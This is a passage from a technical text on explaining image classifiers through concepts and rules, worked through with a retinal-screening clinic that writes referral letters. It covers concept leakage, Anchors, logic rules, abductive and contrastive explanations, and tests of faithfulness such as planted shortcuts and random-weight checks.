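The clinic should first train a second bottleneck with the same number of scores, but random ones. If this random bottleneck classifies about as accurately as the real one, the real one's accuracy is not evidence for or against its concepts. If the random bottleneck is much less accurate, the real scores contain useful information, but their names may still be wrong.

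Next, graders label a sample of the clinic's photographs for every concept. The clinic should count missed findings and false alarms separately, because a rare concept can have high accuracy even if the model never detects it. If a concept's score often disagrees with the graders, the concept should not be named in a letter. When the concept labels came from other images, the clinic can also train a classifier to tell those images from its own. It is reassuring if the classifier can't, but if it easily can, the clinic has reason to grade more of its own photographs.

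The clinic can also use the graders' labels to run a version of the correct-rule test. It trains a separate last layer on the true concepts, then gives that layer the model's scores. Suppose the separate layer classifies 88% of new photographs correctly from the true concepts and 60% from the scores, while the model's own last layer classifies 87% correctly from the same scores. The model's own last layer is then using information in the scores that the concept names do not describe. If all three figures are close, this test gives no sign of a problem.

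To estimate leakage directly, the clinic compares a classifier that uses only the true concepts with one that also uses the scores. It should then repeat the estimate many times, each time shuffling the scores among photographs with the same true concepts, to see how large a value chance alone can produce. If the original estimate is well above the shuffled ones, the scores carry unlisted information about the class, and the clinic should look for the missing concept, such as exudates. If the estimate is near zero, the scores may contain nothing beyond the listed concepts, the listed concepts may already determine the class, or the model may bypass its scores.

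Replacing the scores helps to distinguish these cases. If the prediction never changes, even when the clinic sets every score to its opposite, the model does not use the scores. If replacing them with the true concept values raises accuracy, the model uses the concepts at least partly as their names suggest. If accuracy falls both with the true values and with the model's own rounded scores, the exact scores probably carry hidden information, and the clinic should not print reasons from that model.

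## Stating the reason as a rule

A rule states which findings were enough for the prediction. With a list of concepts and contributions, the reader has to work that out. For example, the clinic's bottleneck model has weights of 2.0 for haemorrhages, 1.5 for microaneurysms and −1.0 for blur, and a bias of −1.5. If every concept score is exactly 0 or 1, a sharp photograph with haemorrhages has a logit of 0.5 without microaneurysms and 2.0 with them, so the model refers the patient either way. The rule for this case is "haemorrhages and not blurred, therefore refer".

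Rules combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and some can also describe relations between parts, such as one finding being above another. A weight counts in every photograph, but this rule applies only to sharp photographs of eyes with haemorrhages. A rule also has no number for each feature, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so the reader can't tell whether the bleeding or the sharpness counted for more.

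### Precision, coverage and agreement

Suppose the clinic tests the rule against its original classifier on 1,000 new photographs. Graders find 120 that are sharp and show haemorrhages, and the classifier refers 114 of them. The rule's precision is how often the classifier gives the stated class when the rule applies, here 114/120 = 95%. Its coverage is how often the rule applies, here 12%. The standard error of the precision is √(0.95 × 0.05/120), or about 2 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

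Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, measures how often the rule, treated as a complete classifier, gives the same answer as the real classifier. Suppose the real classifier refers 300 of the 1,000 patients, while the rule refers these 120 and nobody else. They agree on 114 referrals and on 694 of the other 880 patients, a total of 808, or 81%. This is a modest result, because a rule that refers nobody would already agree on 70%. The rule also leaves 186 referrals unexplained, so the clinic needs other rules for those patients.

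A rule's precision should also be compared with how often the classifier makes the same prediction overall. Here, 95% is informative because the classifier refers only 30% of all photographs. If it referred 95% of them, a rule based on something irrelevant, such as the patient's shoe size, would be about as precise.

### Searching for a sufficient condition

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that looks for a high-precision rule, called an anchor, to explain one prediction. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that almost always lead to the same prediction, whatever else changes. The standard software requires a precision of 95%, according to *A Sea of Words* (2022).

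The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes. It tries every condition that the case meets. If any of the resulting rules reaches the required precision, the method returns the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise rule and tries to extend it. For a patient with a sharp photograph that shows haemorrhages and microaneurysms, the clinic's figures might look like this:

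| Candidate rule for "refer" | Photographs covered | Referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Microaneurysms | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Not blurred | 700 | 175 | 25% |
| Haemorrhages and microaneurysms | 130 | 111 | 85% |
| Haemorrhages and not blurred | 120 | 114 | 95% |

No single condition is precise enough, so the search keeps "haemorrhages" and adds conditions to it. Adding conditions can't increase a rule's coverage, which is why *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the forerunner of Anchors, looks for the shortest rule whose precision is above the threshold.

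The table counts existing photographs, whereas Anchors creates altered versions of the case that keep the conditions and vary the rest. It runs the classifier on a sample of these, so it can guarantee only with high probability that the true precision is at least the threshold. The guarantee covers only the kind of altered cases that the method creates.

For images, the conditions are segments, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method keeps some segments, replaces the rest of the picture and checks whether the prediction stays the same. An anchor might consist of segments 4 and 11, which mean nothing to a patient without the photograph. Someone has to look at the segments and name them, which raises the same difficulties as naming discovered patterns. The altered pictures may also look unlike anything the classifier normally receives. *GANchors* (2019) instead fills in the rest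 of the picture with a generative model, and describes its samples as closer to real data.

The clinic could use named concepts instead of segments as the conditions, as in the table, but it would then depend on its graders or concept detectors. If a detector mistakes microaneurysms for haemorrhages, the rule can reach 95% precision and still use the wrong term for the lesions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also found in a user study that people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or none. This supports stating explanations as rules, but it doesn't show how well rules work for someone who cannot check whether the conditions hold.

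### Trees and logic layers over concept scores

A decision tree tests conditions in order, for example whether the haemorrhage score is above 0.5 and then whether the blur score is. Each path through the tree is a rule, and the letter only has to give the one that the patient's photograph followed. If the tree is the last part of a bottleneck model, this path is the calculation that turned the scores into a class. A clinic can also fit a tree to an existing classifier's predictions, but the path then only approximates how the classifier reached its prediction, so the clinic has to measure how often the tree and the classifier agree.

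Trees also exploit leakage easily. In the earlier example, the haemorrhage score was 0.9 with exudates and 0.8 without. A tree can split at 0.85, and the condition "haemorrhage score above 0.85" then actually tests for exudates. Allowing splits only at 0.5 prevents the tree from exploiting leakage this way.

A yes-or-no question is awkward to train together with a neural network, because a small change in a score usually leaves the answer the same. Logic layers therefore calculate with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In product logic, one of the systems that *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) describes, "x and y" is xy, and "x or y" is x + y − xy. "Not x" is usually 1 − x. A photograph with scores of 0.9 for haemorrhages, 0.6 for microaneurysms and 0.2 for blur satisfies "haemorrhages and not blurred" to a degree of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "haemorrhages or microaneurysms"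 to a degree of 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.96.

The layer still has to learn which concepts belong in the rule. *CLMN* (2025), which works on text, uses two small networks for each pair of class and concept. One estimates whether the concept's presence or absence counts, and the other estimates how relevant the concept is to the case. According to the paper, the rules alone would probably predict poorly because they ignore much of the information the model has about the text. A classifier that adds this information back has a side channel, so the printed rule no longer accounts for everything the classifier used.

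### Rules about how parts are arranged

The rule "haemorrhages and not blurred" only lists what is present and absent. Inductive logic programming can also learn relations, because it works from facts such as "this image contains a nose" and "the nose is above the mouth".

Rabold and colleagues tried it on artificial faces. Half had the eyes, nose and mouth in the usual places, and the rest had them mixed up. They trained three networks to tell the two kinds apart, and all three were more than 99% accurate. For each network, they fitted detectors for eyes, noses and mouths to its activations and converted the detected positions into relations. They then gave 100 images, with the network's own answers, to a program called Aleph.

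Aleph picks one image that the network accepted as a face and writes down all the facts about it as a long rule. It then drops conditions to get a more general rule that covers many accepted images and few or no rejected ones. It sets aside the images that this rule covers and starts again with one that remains. For one network, it found that an image is a face if the nose is above the mouth and some third part, which can only be an eye, is above the nose.

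The rules agreed with the three networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 images, which included the 100 Aleph learned from. But the networks were almost always right, so any correct description of a face would have agreed with them about as often, even one written without examining the networks. The team also did not check whether eyes, nose and mouth covered everything the networks used.

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CoReX. It treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a concept, traces how much the filter contributed to the prediction and where in the image, and passes the important filters to Aleph. People can then name the filters by looking at sample images. One resulting rule is that an object is a teapot rather than a vase if its spout is to the right of its handle, which fits teapots that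 face right.

The team then silenced filters in the network, first only those too unimportant to be passed to Aleph, and then also those in Aleph's rules. If the rules contained the filters the network depended on, the extra silencing should lower its F1 score.

| Images | Agreement of rules with network | F1, unimportant concepts silenced | F1, rule concepts silenced as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial faces, training images | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
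| Artificial faces, test images | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Portraits of women and men, test images | 99.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Colon tissue, test images | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Teapots and vases, training images | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement was almost perfect in every row, but the effect of silencing ranged from very large to none. The network didn't need the spout or handle to recognise a teapot. It may have used them and then relied on other features when they were silenced, but the rule doesn't identify any feature whose loss would have made the network classify the teapot as a vase.

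For the faces, the large drop is good evidence that the network needed the concepts in the rules. Silencing a filter removes a part altogether, so it doesn't test whether the network needed the relation between parts. But both classes of artificial faces contain the same parts, so a network can only tell them apart by the arrangement. We can't be sure that a network uses the arrangement to tell teapots from vases.

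Four bird experts also ranked explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. They preferred rules in words combined with heatmaps to either on its own. Their rankings agreed fairly well for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all for blackbirds (0.18). The result is a little discouraging for readers without the image, who cannot use the combined version.

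### Turning the network's own units into conditions

CoReX learns rules that imitate a network's answers, whereas *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weighted sum in the network's last layer. It adds the units' contributions to the bias, largest first, until the original class wins. In the bottleneck example, the bias was −1.5 and haemorrhages contributed 1.8, which gives 0.3. That is enough for "refer", so the method would select haemorrhages and leave out microaneurysms, although these contributed another 0.9.

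The method then turns each selected unit into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of an image. The predicate is true when the unit's activation reaches a threshold, which is the unit's lowest activation in any training image of the class it was selected for. For units with negative activations, the comparison reverses. To find what the predicate responds to, the method blurs regions of the image until the predicate becomes false. Blurring is an unusual change, so the activation may sometimes fall because of the blur and not because a particular object disappeared.

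A predicate can be true of an image without being part of the reason for the prediction. In one class of everyday photographs, a predicate was true of 78.1% of the images, but the method needed its unit to reproduce the prediction in only 10.0%. Across four networks, the typical image had 2 to 15 true predicates, of which the method selected 1 to 7. A letter that listed every true predicate would include many that are not needed to reproduce the prediction.

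Naming the predicates is harder. One predicate responded to both fox ears and church towers, perhaps because both are triangular. People see the resemblance at once when the regions are highlighted, but someone explaining the prediction in a letter has to choose a word for it.

The study of 465 people tested whether these explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants saw images with the classifier's answers, and all but one group also saw regions highlighted by one of several methods. They then guessed its answers for new images. A utility score of 1 means a group did as well as the one that saw no explanation. VisionLogic scored 1.25 on huskies and wolves, 1.10 on otters and beavers, and 0.98 on two kinds of fox. Two older methods, ACE and CRAFT, scored between 0.89 and 1.01.

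In the husky task, where the aim was to detect a bias in the classifier, accuracy in the last session was 91.0% with VisionLogic and 70.3% without an explanation. This is a large practical benefit, but participants saw the explanations as coloured overlays and worked out the concepts for themselves, so the study provides little evidence of how well the same predicates would work as words.

### Concepts that are enough, and concepts whose removal changes the answer

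"Because of haemorrhages" can mean that haemorrhages were enough for the referral, or that the patient would not have been referred without them. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define an explanation for each meaning:

- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that fixes the prediction. While they remain in the activation, the class stays the same whichever of the other concepts one erases.
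- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the class.

Both must be minimal, meaning the set no longer works if you remove any concept from it. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest set that works.

Suppose haemorrhages contribute 1.8 to a patient's logit, microaneurysms 0.9 and exudates 0.8, with a bias of −1.5. Haemorrhages alone give a positive logit of 0.3, so they are an abductive explanation. Microaneurysms and exudates together give 0.2, so they are another, though a larger set. The contrastive explanations are haemorrhages with microaneurysms, whose erasure leaves −0.7, and haemorrhages with exudates, whose erasure leaves −0.6. Erasing any one concept does not change the prediction, so a test that erased them one at a time would make all three seem irrelevant.

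Checking these definitions directly is infeasible for a long list of concepts. With 300 concepts, showing that one of them fixes the prediction takes 2²⁹⁹ runs, one for every combination of the other 299. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, the worst case for an abductive explanation is when all other concepts are erased, so a single run is enough to check it.

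The simplest search tries every concept alone and every pair, which makes 45,150 sets for a list of 300 concepts. Another search uses the fact that every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one, as in the example. It tests a set that overlaps with all the contrastive explanations found so far. Each test leads to a new explanation, which is abductive if the set passes and contrastive if it fails. A third search takes explanations found for one image and tries them on other images of the same kind. Each run had a limit of ten hours, and with the slowest of three ways to erase concepts, the searches found no abductive explanations in the main experiments.

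The faster methods produced too many explanations. Correctly classified cars had an average of 548 abductive explanations per image in one setting, and satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture had about 10,000. Short explanations tended to apply to more images. In each of the four cases the team examined most closely, the right way of erasing yielded a set of five or fewer explanations, at least one of which applied to each image. Such a set gives an engineer a compact summary, but for a single letter, someone must still choose one reason from hundreds that are equally valid by the definition.

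### What the guarantee assumes

The assumption about restored concepts fails whenever a concept counts against the prediction. If the example also includes blur, which contributes −1.0, the logit falls to 1.0 and the classifier still refers the patient. Haemorrhages alone still give 0.3, so they pass the single run. But if microaneurysms and exudates are erased and blur is left in, the logit is −0.7. Haemorrhages therefore do not guarantee the prediction, and a false explanation has passed the single run. The team reports experimental support for the assumption in its networks, but a clinic whose rule contains "not blurred" should test the assumption again.

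The definition also requires an erasure that leaves every other concept's strength unchanged. When two concepts are close together, this can require a large change to the activation. In the two-number layer, the haemorrhage vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the microaneurysm vector is (0.8, 0.6), so an activation of (4, 2) scores 4 for haemorrhages and 4.4 for microaneurysms. The only activation that scores 0 and 4.4 is about (12.6, −9.4). It is about 14 away from the original, although the average photographs with and without haemorrhages are only 5 apart. We can learn little about real eyes from the classifier's answer for such an activation.

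Finally, minimality is a property of a set of vectors, and it applies to a concept such as haemorrhages only if the vector labelled "haemorrhages" represents them. Canizales and colleagues take their concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder. When CLIP itself was the classifier, one of the most widely applicable explanations for pictures of ships was the set "boat, sausage, wreck, sea". CLIP may respond to something elongated, but the "sausage" vector could equally be at fault. For other classifiers, the method also has to convert activations to CLIP's format and back. One type of network gave more odd explanations than the rest, and the team suggests that poor conversions, not the network's reasoning, may be the cause.

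### Rules that fit the predictions and misstate the reason

Suppose the classifier responds only to microaneurysms, and all 120 of the clinic's sharp photographs with haemorrhages also show microaneurysms. The rule "haemorrhages and not blurred" still has 95% precision (114/120), even though it names the wrong sign. Adding more photographs from the same archive won't expose the mistake, but adding 20 sharp photographs with haemorrhages and no microaneurysms might. If the classifier refers only two of those 20, precision falls to 116/140, or 83%.

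CoReX shows that different rules can fit nearly the same predictions. In the portraits, one of Aleph's rules included an artefact at the border of an image. When Finzel and colleagues prevented Aleph from using the artefact, it found other rules that covered all the same images except one outlier. The researchers regard this as an improvement, and it may be one if the aim is to correct the rules. But nobody had changed the network. If the border did influence its predictions, the new rules hid a fault in the network that the old ones had revealed.

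Rules written by experts are even less closely tied to the classifier. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which ranks such rules for each image. FLUENT scores a rule by multiplying three quantities: how often images of the rule's class get the label that the classifier gave, how common the rule's concepts are, and how often the concept detectors would produce the outputs they did if the rule were true. If several combinations of concepts satisfy the rule, FLUENT adds their scores. It then divides the rule's score by the total for all rules to get a confidence.

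For example, the clinic's doctors might write three rules: refer if there are haemorrhages and the photograph is sharp, refer if it is blurred, and otherwise do not refer. Suppose 20% of eyes have haemorrhages and 30% of photographs are blurred. The classifier assigns the label "refer" to 90% of the patients who need it and 20% of the others. The haemorrhage detector responds to 85% of eyes with haemorrhages and 10% of those without, and the blur detector finds no blur in 95% of sharp photographs and 20% of blurred ones. For a photograph labelled "refer", with haemorrhages and no blur detected, the haemorrhage rule scores 0.9 × (0.85 × 0.2) × (0.95 × 0.7) = 0.102. The blur rule scores 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.054, and the last rule scores 0.011. Dividing each score by the total gives confidences of 61%, 32% and 6%.

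The blur rule scores so well partly because it is short. FLUENT uses only the detectors for the concepts in a rule, so the blur rule's confidence is not multiplied by the 25% chance of a haemorrhage report. If it were, the blur rule's confidence would be 11% and the haemorrhage rule's would be 81%. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that their score can favour shorter rules.

None of these numbers depends on how the classifier arrived at "refer". The team says that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process, and its results confirm this. On artificial images with three classes, one weak classifier labelled 39.0% of the images correctly, while the selected rule belonged to the correct class for 85.3% of them. The rule's class therefore differed from the classifier's prediction on at least 46% of the images, and on those images the rule can hardly have been the reason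 for the prediction.

On photographs of three groups of bees, the rules did worse than the classifier for all 12 networks tested, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. One network labelled 99.7% of the bees correctly, but the selected rule was right for only 85.8%, with an average confidence of 0.97. The team has not yet tested the explanations on users and advises against using the confidence to decide which explanations to show.

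A rule from FLUENT could still be useful to the clinic as a statement of which medical criteria the photograph seems to meet. The letter would have to present the rule that way and say that the doctors wrote it, because FLUENT could produce exactly the same rule for a classifier that had responded only to blur.

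## Checking that an explanation is faithful

A list of concepts or a rule can match a classifier's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. To check for this, the clinic needs experiments in which it either knows the right reason or changes something and observes the result. It should first test the explanation method on a classifier with a deliberate fault, because a method that misses a known fault is unlikely to reveal an unknown one. The remaining tests use the clinic's own classifier.

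### Planting a shortcut

The clinic copies its training photographs, adds a date stamp to every copy labelled "refer", and trains a second classifier on the copies. It must then confirm that this classifier uses the stamp. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score to measure this. They take images that lack the shortcut and that the classifier assigns to other classes, add the shortcut, and calculate the percentage that move to the class it marks. If the second classifier labels 400 unstamped photographs "do not refer" and changes 372 of them to "refer" once they are stamped, the score is 93%. The team required a score above 85% for a classifier with a shortcut and below 10% for a normal one.

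Researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, so that some classifiers would learn to use these features as shortcuts. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but struggled to detect the blur even when it was listed. When the list contained only legitimate concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of classifiers with shortcuts from those of normal ones. Such a test can miss a real difference if it has little data, but an analyst in a clinic would be worse off than the researchers, with no normal classifier for comparison. False alarms were less of a problem for TCAV than for heatmaps, which often marked the tag even when the classifier ignored it.

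The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for TCAV and no explanation.

| Explanation | Warned of shortcuts? | Normal classifier | Classifier with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | no | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | yes | 3 | 2 |
| None | no | 4 | 4 |
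| None | yes | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV explanations and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. The warning also lowered their rating of the normal classifier, so it may have made them stricter in general.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view: according to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. The researchers in the caption experiment and the 2026 test of ICON also used planted features, but they knew what to look for.

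The clinic should therefore run the test with the stamp on its list of concepts, with the stamp off the list, and with blur instead of a stamp. If the method finds the stamp only when it is on the list, the clinic can check whether a discovery method finds a pattern for it. If the method misses planted blur, a letter that doesn't mention blur is no evidence that the classifier didn't use it. A method that passes may still miss weaker clues, because a stamp on every "refer" photograph is an unusually strong one. Stamping only 70% would be a harder and more realistic test.

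### Changing the concept in the photograph

The causal concept effect measures how much a concept changes the classifier's output on average:

E[p | do(c = 1)] − E[p | do(c = 0)]

Here p is the output, such as the probability of "refer", and E is the average over photographs. The term do(c = 1) means adding the concept to every photograph, and do(c = 0) means removing it from every photograph, with everything else unchanged. Comparing photographs that already have the concept with photographs that don't gives a different and often misleading answer.

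The earlier classifier, which refers all blurred photographs and no sharp ones, has a referral rate 40 points higher for photographs with haemorrhages than for those without. But painting haemorrhages in or out doesn't change which photographs are blurred. The classifier refers the same 180 of the 1,000 photographs either way, so the causal concept effect is zero.

Effects can also cancel out in an average. If adding haemorrhages raised the probability by 0.4 in half the photographs and lowered it by 0.4 in the rest, the average effect would again be zero. The relevant figure for one patient's letter is the change in probability when an editor removes the haemorrhages from that patient's photograph.

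The formula is valid only if the edit changes nothing else. Painting over a haemorrhage may leave a smooth patch that the classifier may respond to. As a control, the clinic can use the same tool to paint over a healthy area of retina of the same size. If the probability of "refer" falls by 0.30 when the haemorrhage is painted over and by 0.28 in the control, the fall is almost no evidence that the classifier responds to the haemorrhage. An eye doctor should also check that the edited photograph still looks like a real eye.

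### Changing the concept inside the network

An activation is often easier to edit than a photograph. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) edited the activations of a network that classifies faces as real or as deepfakes, which are faces that software has swapped or altered. They found 16 concepts in a late layer and gave each two vectors. One detects the concept, and the other is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept's value changes. This let them write an activation as a neutral part plus the contributions of the 16 concepts.

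One test combined the neutral part of one image's activation with the concept values of another image. The network's prediction for the combined activation matched its prediction for the second image in 87.34% of cases. Another test added or removed concepts in misclassified images to correct the network's prediction, which worked for 99.8% of them.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline. About 78% of the test images were fakes. If the team drew its pairs at random and the network was mostly right, the two predictions would match for about 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of pairs without any transfer. The team also chose 16 concepts partly based on the results of these two tests. And with only two classes, a large enough push in any of many directions will correct an error. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 99.8% is due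 to these particular concepts.

The concepts' names are much less certain than their effects. Vanian and colleagues chose the names by looking at sample images, measuring each concept's effect on the prediction, and comparing its location with parts of the face. The highest overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.30, between hair and a concept they named "fake-forehead". "Fake-mouth" reached only 0.07, with the lower lip. "Fake-neck" was active in 97% of the real faces in the test set, so a reader who saw it given as a reason would wrongly conclude that the neck showed signs of forgery. As with insertion and deletion scores, swapping the names would not have changed either success rate.

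If editing part of the activation changes the prediction, that part can control the output. It may still be named incorrectly, and it may not have influenced any real prediction. Suppose the logit for "refer" is a₁ + 3a₂ − 2, and a₂ is zero for every photograph in the clinic's archive. Setting a₂ to 1 raises the logit by 3 and reverses many predictions, but a₂ can't explain why the classifier referred one patient and not another. The clinic should keep its edits within the range of values that occur in real photographs, and compare their effects with those of edits of the same size in random directions.

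Combining the two kinds of edit can show whether a change to the photograph affects the prediction through the named concept. Suppose painting out the blood lowers the haemorrhage score from 0.9 to 0.1 and the logit from 2.0 to 0.4. The clinic then runs the edited photograph again, moving the activation along the haemorrhage CAV until the score is back at 0.9. If the logit returns to 1.8, most of the effect of the blood seems to pass through that score. If it stays near 0.4, the classifier responded to the blood in some other way. The control edits are still necessary.

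### Random weights and new samples of concept images

Some heatmaps look much the same for trained and random networks, and explanations in words can have the same fault. To check for it, the clinic splits its classifier at the layer where it fitted the CAVs and replaces the weights of the upper part with random numbers. The concept scores stay the same because they depend only on the lower part, but the predictions become arbitrary, so the reasons given for them should change. A letter that only lists the concepts found in the photograph won't change, which shows that it doesn't explain the decision.

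A TCAV score from a single random copy can be misleading. If the random upper part is close to a weighted sum, the gradient is nearly the same for every photograph, so each concept's score will be close to 0 or 1. About half of the random copies would then give haemorrhages a score near 1, higher than the 0.82 in the earlier example. The clinic should therefore make perhaps 20 random copies and check whether the same concepts rank highest in most of them. If they do, the ranking depends little on what the classifier learned.

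Randomising the lower part as well tests the concept detectors. Even random layers preserve some information about colour and brightness, so a separator fitted to them might detect haemorrhages in 80% of cases. If the trained network's separator reaches 82%, that is little evidence that the network learned anything about haemorrhages. Passing either version of the test is only a minimum requirement, since a classifier that had learned to use blur could also pass.

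The clinic should also refit its CAVs to random resamples of its concept photographs and check whether the letters change. For haemorrhages, it could draw 200 photographs at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and refit the CAV, repeating this 50 times. If haemorrhages are the main reason in a patient's letter in 48 of the 50 versions, the choice of photographs makes little difference. If they are the main reason in only 29, the letter should not single them out. This test can't reveal a fault that runs through the whole set, such as microaneurysms in nearly every eye with haemorrhages.

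### Testing each concept separately

A method can be reliable for one concept and unreliable for another. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets. It scored three concepts: "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, produced one set of scores, and a vision-language model produced another.

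The team divided each photograph into about seven segments, blacked out different combinations of them 50 times, and recorded how each score changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly the blacking-out affected a concept's region and how much the concept's score changed. They also added a date or a hospital logo to each photograph and measured how much the parts that mattered before and after overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four datasets.

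| Source and concept | Faithfulness | Stability, date added | Stability, logo added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesion | 0.41–0.62 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Vision-language model, lesion | 0.18–0.45 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Vision-language model, vessels | 0.58–0.71 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
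| Vision-language model, optic disc | 0.17–0.38 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

A single average for each source would hide most of this. The vision-language model was more faithful for vessels, and MedSAM was more faithful for lesions. Stability alone isn't enough, because a score that never changes would be perfectly stable but give the patient no information. The vision-language model's lesion scores had a similar problem. Adding a date hardly changed them, but hiding the lesions didn't consistently change them either.

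With ten photographs per dataset, many of the differences could be due to chance. Each segment also covers about a seventh of the picture, so blacking one out usually removes several structures. "Lesion" combines haemorrhages, microaneurysms and other findings, which the clinic must distinguish. The clinic could instead paint out one finding at a time and record every score. If removing only the microaneurysms lowers the haemorrhage score by 0.5 and removing only the haemorrhages lowers it by 0.6, the score responds to both findings.

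Mollapour and colleagues tested the concept scores, not a diagnostic classifier, and they state that their results are not causal proof. Their method can show that a haemorrhage score responds to the right part of a photograph, but not that a patient's referral depended on that score.

### Whether a few concepts are enough

A letter that gives two or three reasons implies that they were enough for the prediction. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested a similar claim with pieces of images in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. For each of 1,000 everyday classes, they extracted six concepts, found the image crop that best matched each one, and joined the six crops into a new picture. They used only crops from images that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the crops came from images the network had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden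 spoon and rugby ball, yet it labelled the combined picture "basketball".

This worked for 71% of the classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer of a standard network, 30% with concepts from an earlier layer, and 43% with a network trained to resist small malicious changes to images. One failure was the combined picture for "Alaskan malamute", which the network rated as more likely to be an Eskimo dog. The six concepts evidently described a more general type of dog. However, the test uses the crops themselves, and a crop may contain much more than the word in a letter conveys.

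*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) builds the faithfulness requirement into a new classifier. A fixed model scores the concepts in an image. A network called Merlin then selects a few of them, and a second network, Arthur, predicts the class from those alone or answers "don't know". During training, a third network, Morgana, selects concepts to make Arthur choose a wrong class.

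Without Morgana, Merlin could use his selections as a code for the answer. Every retina has blood vessels and an optic disc, so he could select "blood vessels" whenever the answer is "refer" and "optic disc" whenever it is "do not refer". Arthur could learn the code and be right every time, but the stated reasons would be meaningless. Morgana can exploit this code by selecting "blood vessels" for a healthy eye, so training pushes Arthur to rely on concepts that distinguish the classes.

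The team reports completeness, the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection, and soundness, the share for which Arthur gives either the right class or "don't know" when Morgana makes the selection. With 32 concepts per image, completeness was 83.3% on 100 everyday classes and 67.0% on 1,000, and soundness was above 99.9% on both. An ordinary network's accuracy was 81.5% on the 100 classes and 76.0% on the 1,000.

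Earlier theory turns these measures into a guarantee about precision, which here means how often another image with the same selected concept values belongs to the same class. For two classes,

precision ≥ 1 − e − ks/(1 − e + ks/B).

The errors e and s are the shortfalls in completeness and soundness for the worse of the two classes, and B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The number k is large if misleading concepts can be concentrated in a few images of one class, or if Morgana is much worse than Merlin at finding persuasive selections. Suppose the measured errors are e = 0.08 and s = 0.01, and the classes are equally common. Precision is then guaranteed to be at least 91% if k is 1, but only 74% if k is 20.

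There is no general way to estimate k from data, and Turan and colleagues do not calculate the guarantee for their experiments. They can't measure precision directly either, because with thousands of continuous concept scores, two images almost never have exactly the same ones. High soundness means that the Morgana they trained rarely fooled Arthur, but a stronger adversary might find selections that would.

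Even a perfect guarantee would leave out much of what the patient's letter claims. It concerns whether the selected concepts predict the class label, and the team says that it isn't causal. In the clinic's original training data, for example, blur predicts the label "refer" well. The guarantee also covers the concept scores but not the concepts' names, and it applies only to the new classifier's predictions.

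The team's own test with planted shortcuts supports this caution. The test used computer-drawn scenes in three classes, and every training image contained a shortcut that was missing from the test images. The new classifier got 94.2% of the test images right, while an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts got 95.0%. When 1% of the training images lacked the shortcut, the new classifier did better, with 97.1% against 94.8%. With seven classes, it was ahead by 92.2% to 90.7% even when every training image contained the shortcut, but it still scored about six points lower than on images with the shortcut.

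### Results that should stop the letters

The clinic should set its passing thresholds before running the tests, or it will be tempted to adjust the concepts until they pass. For example, it might require graders to find blood in at least 95% of photographs with a high haemorrhage score. The table applies to letters that say "because of haemorrhages", and the clinic needs a similar table for every other concept it plans to name.

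| What must be true | Test | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows haemorrhages | Graders examine new photographs with high scores, including some with an added date or logo | Blood is missing from more photographs than the limit allows, or the added mark raises the score |
| The score tracks haemorrhages | An editor removes haemorrhages and microaneurysms separately | The score falls about as much without microaneurysms as without haemorrhages |
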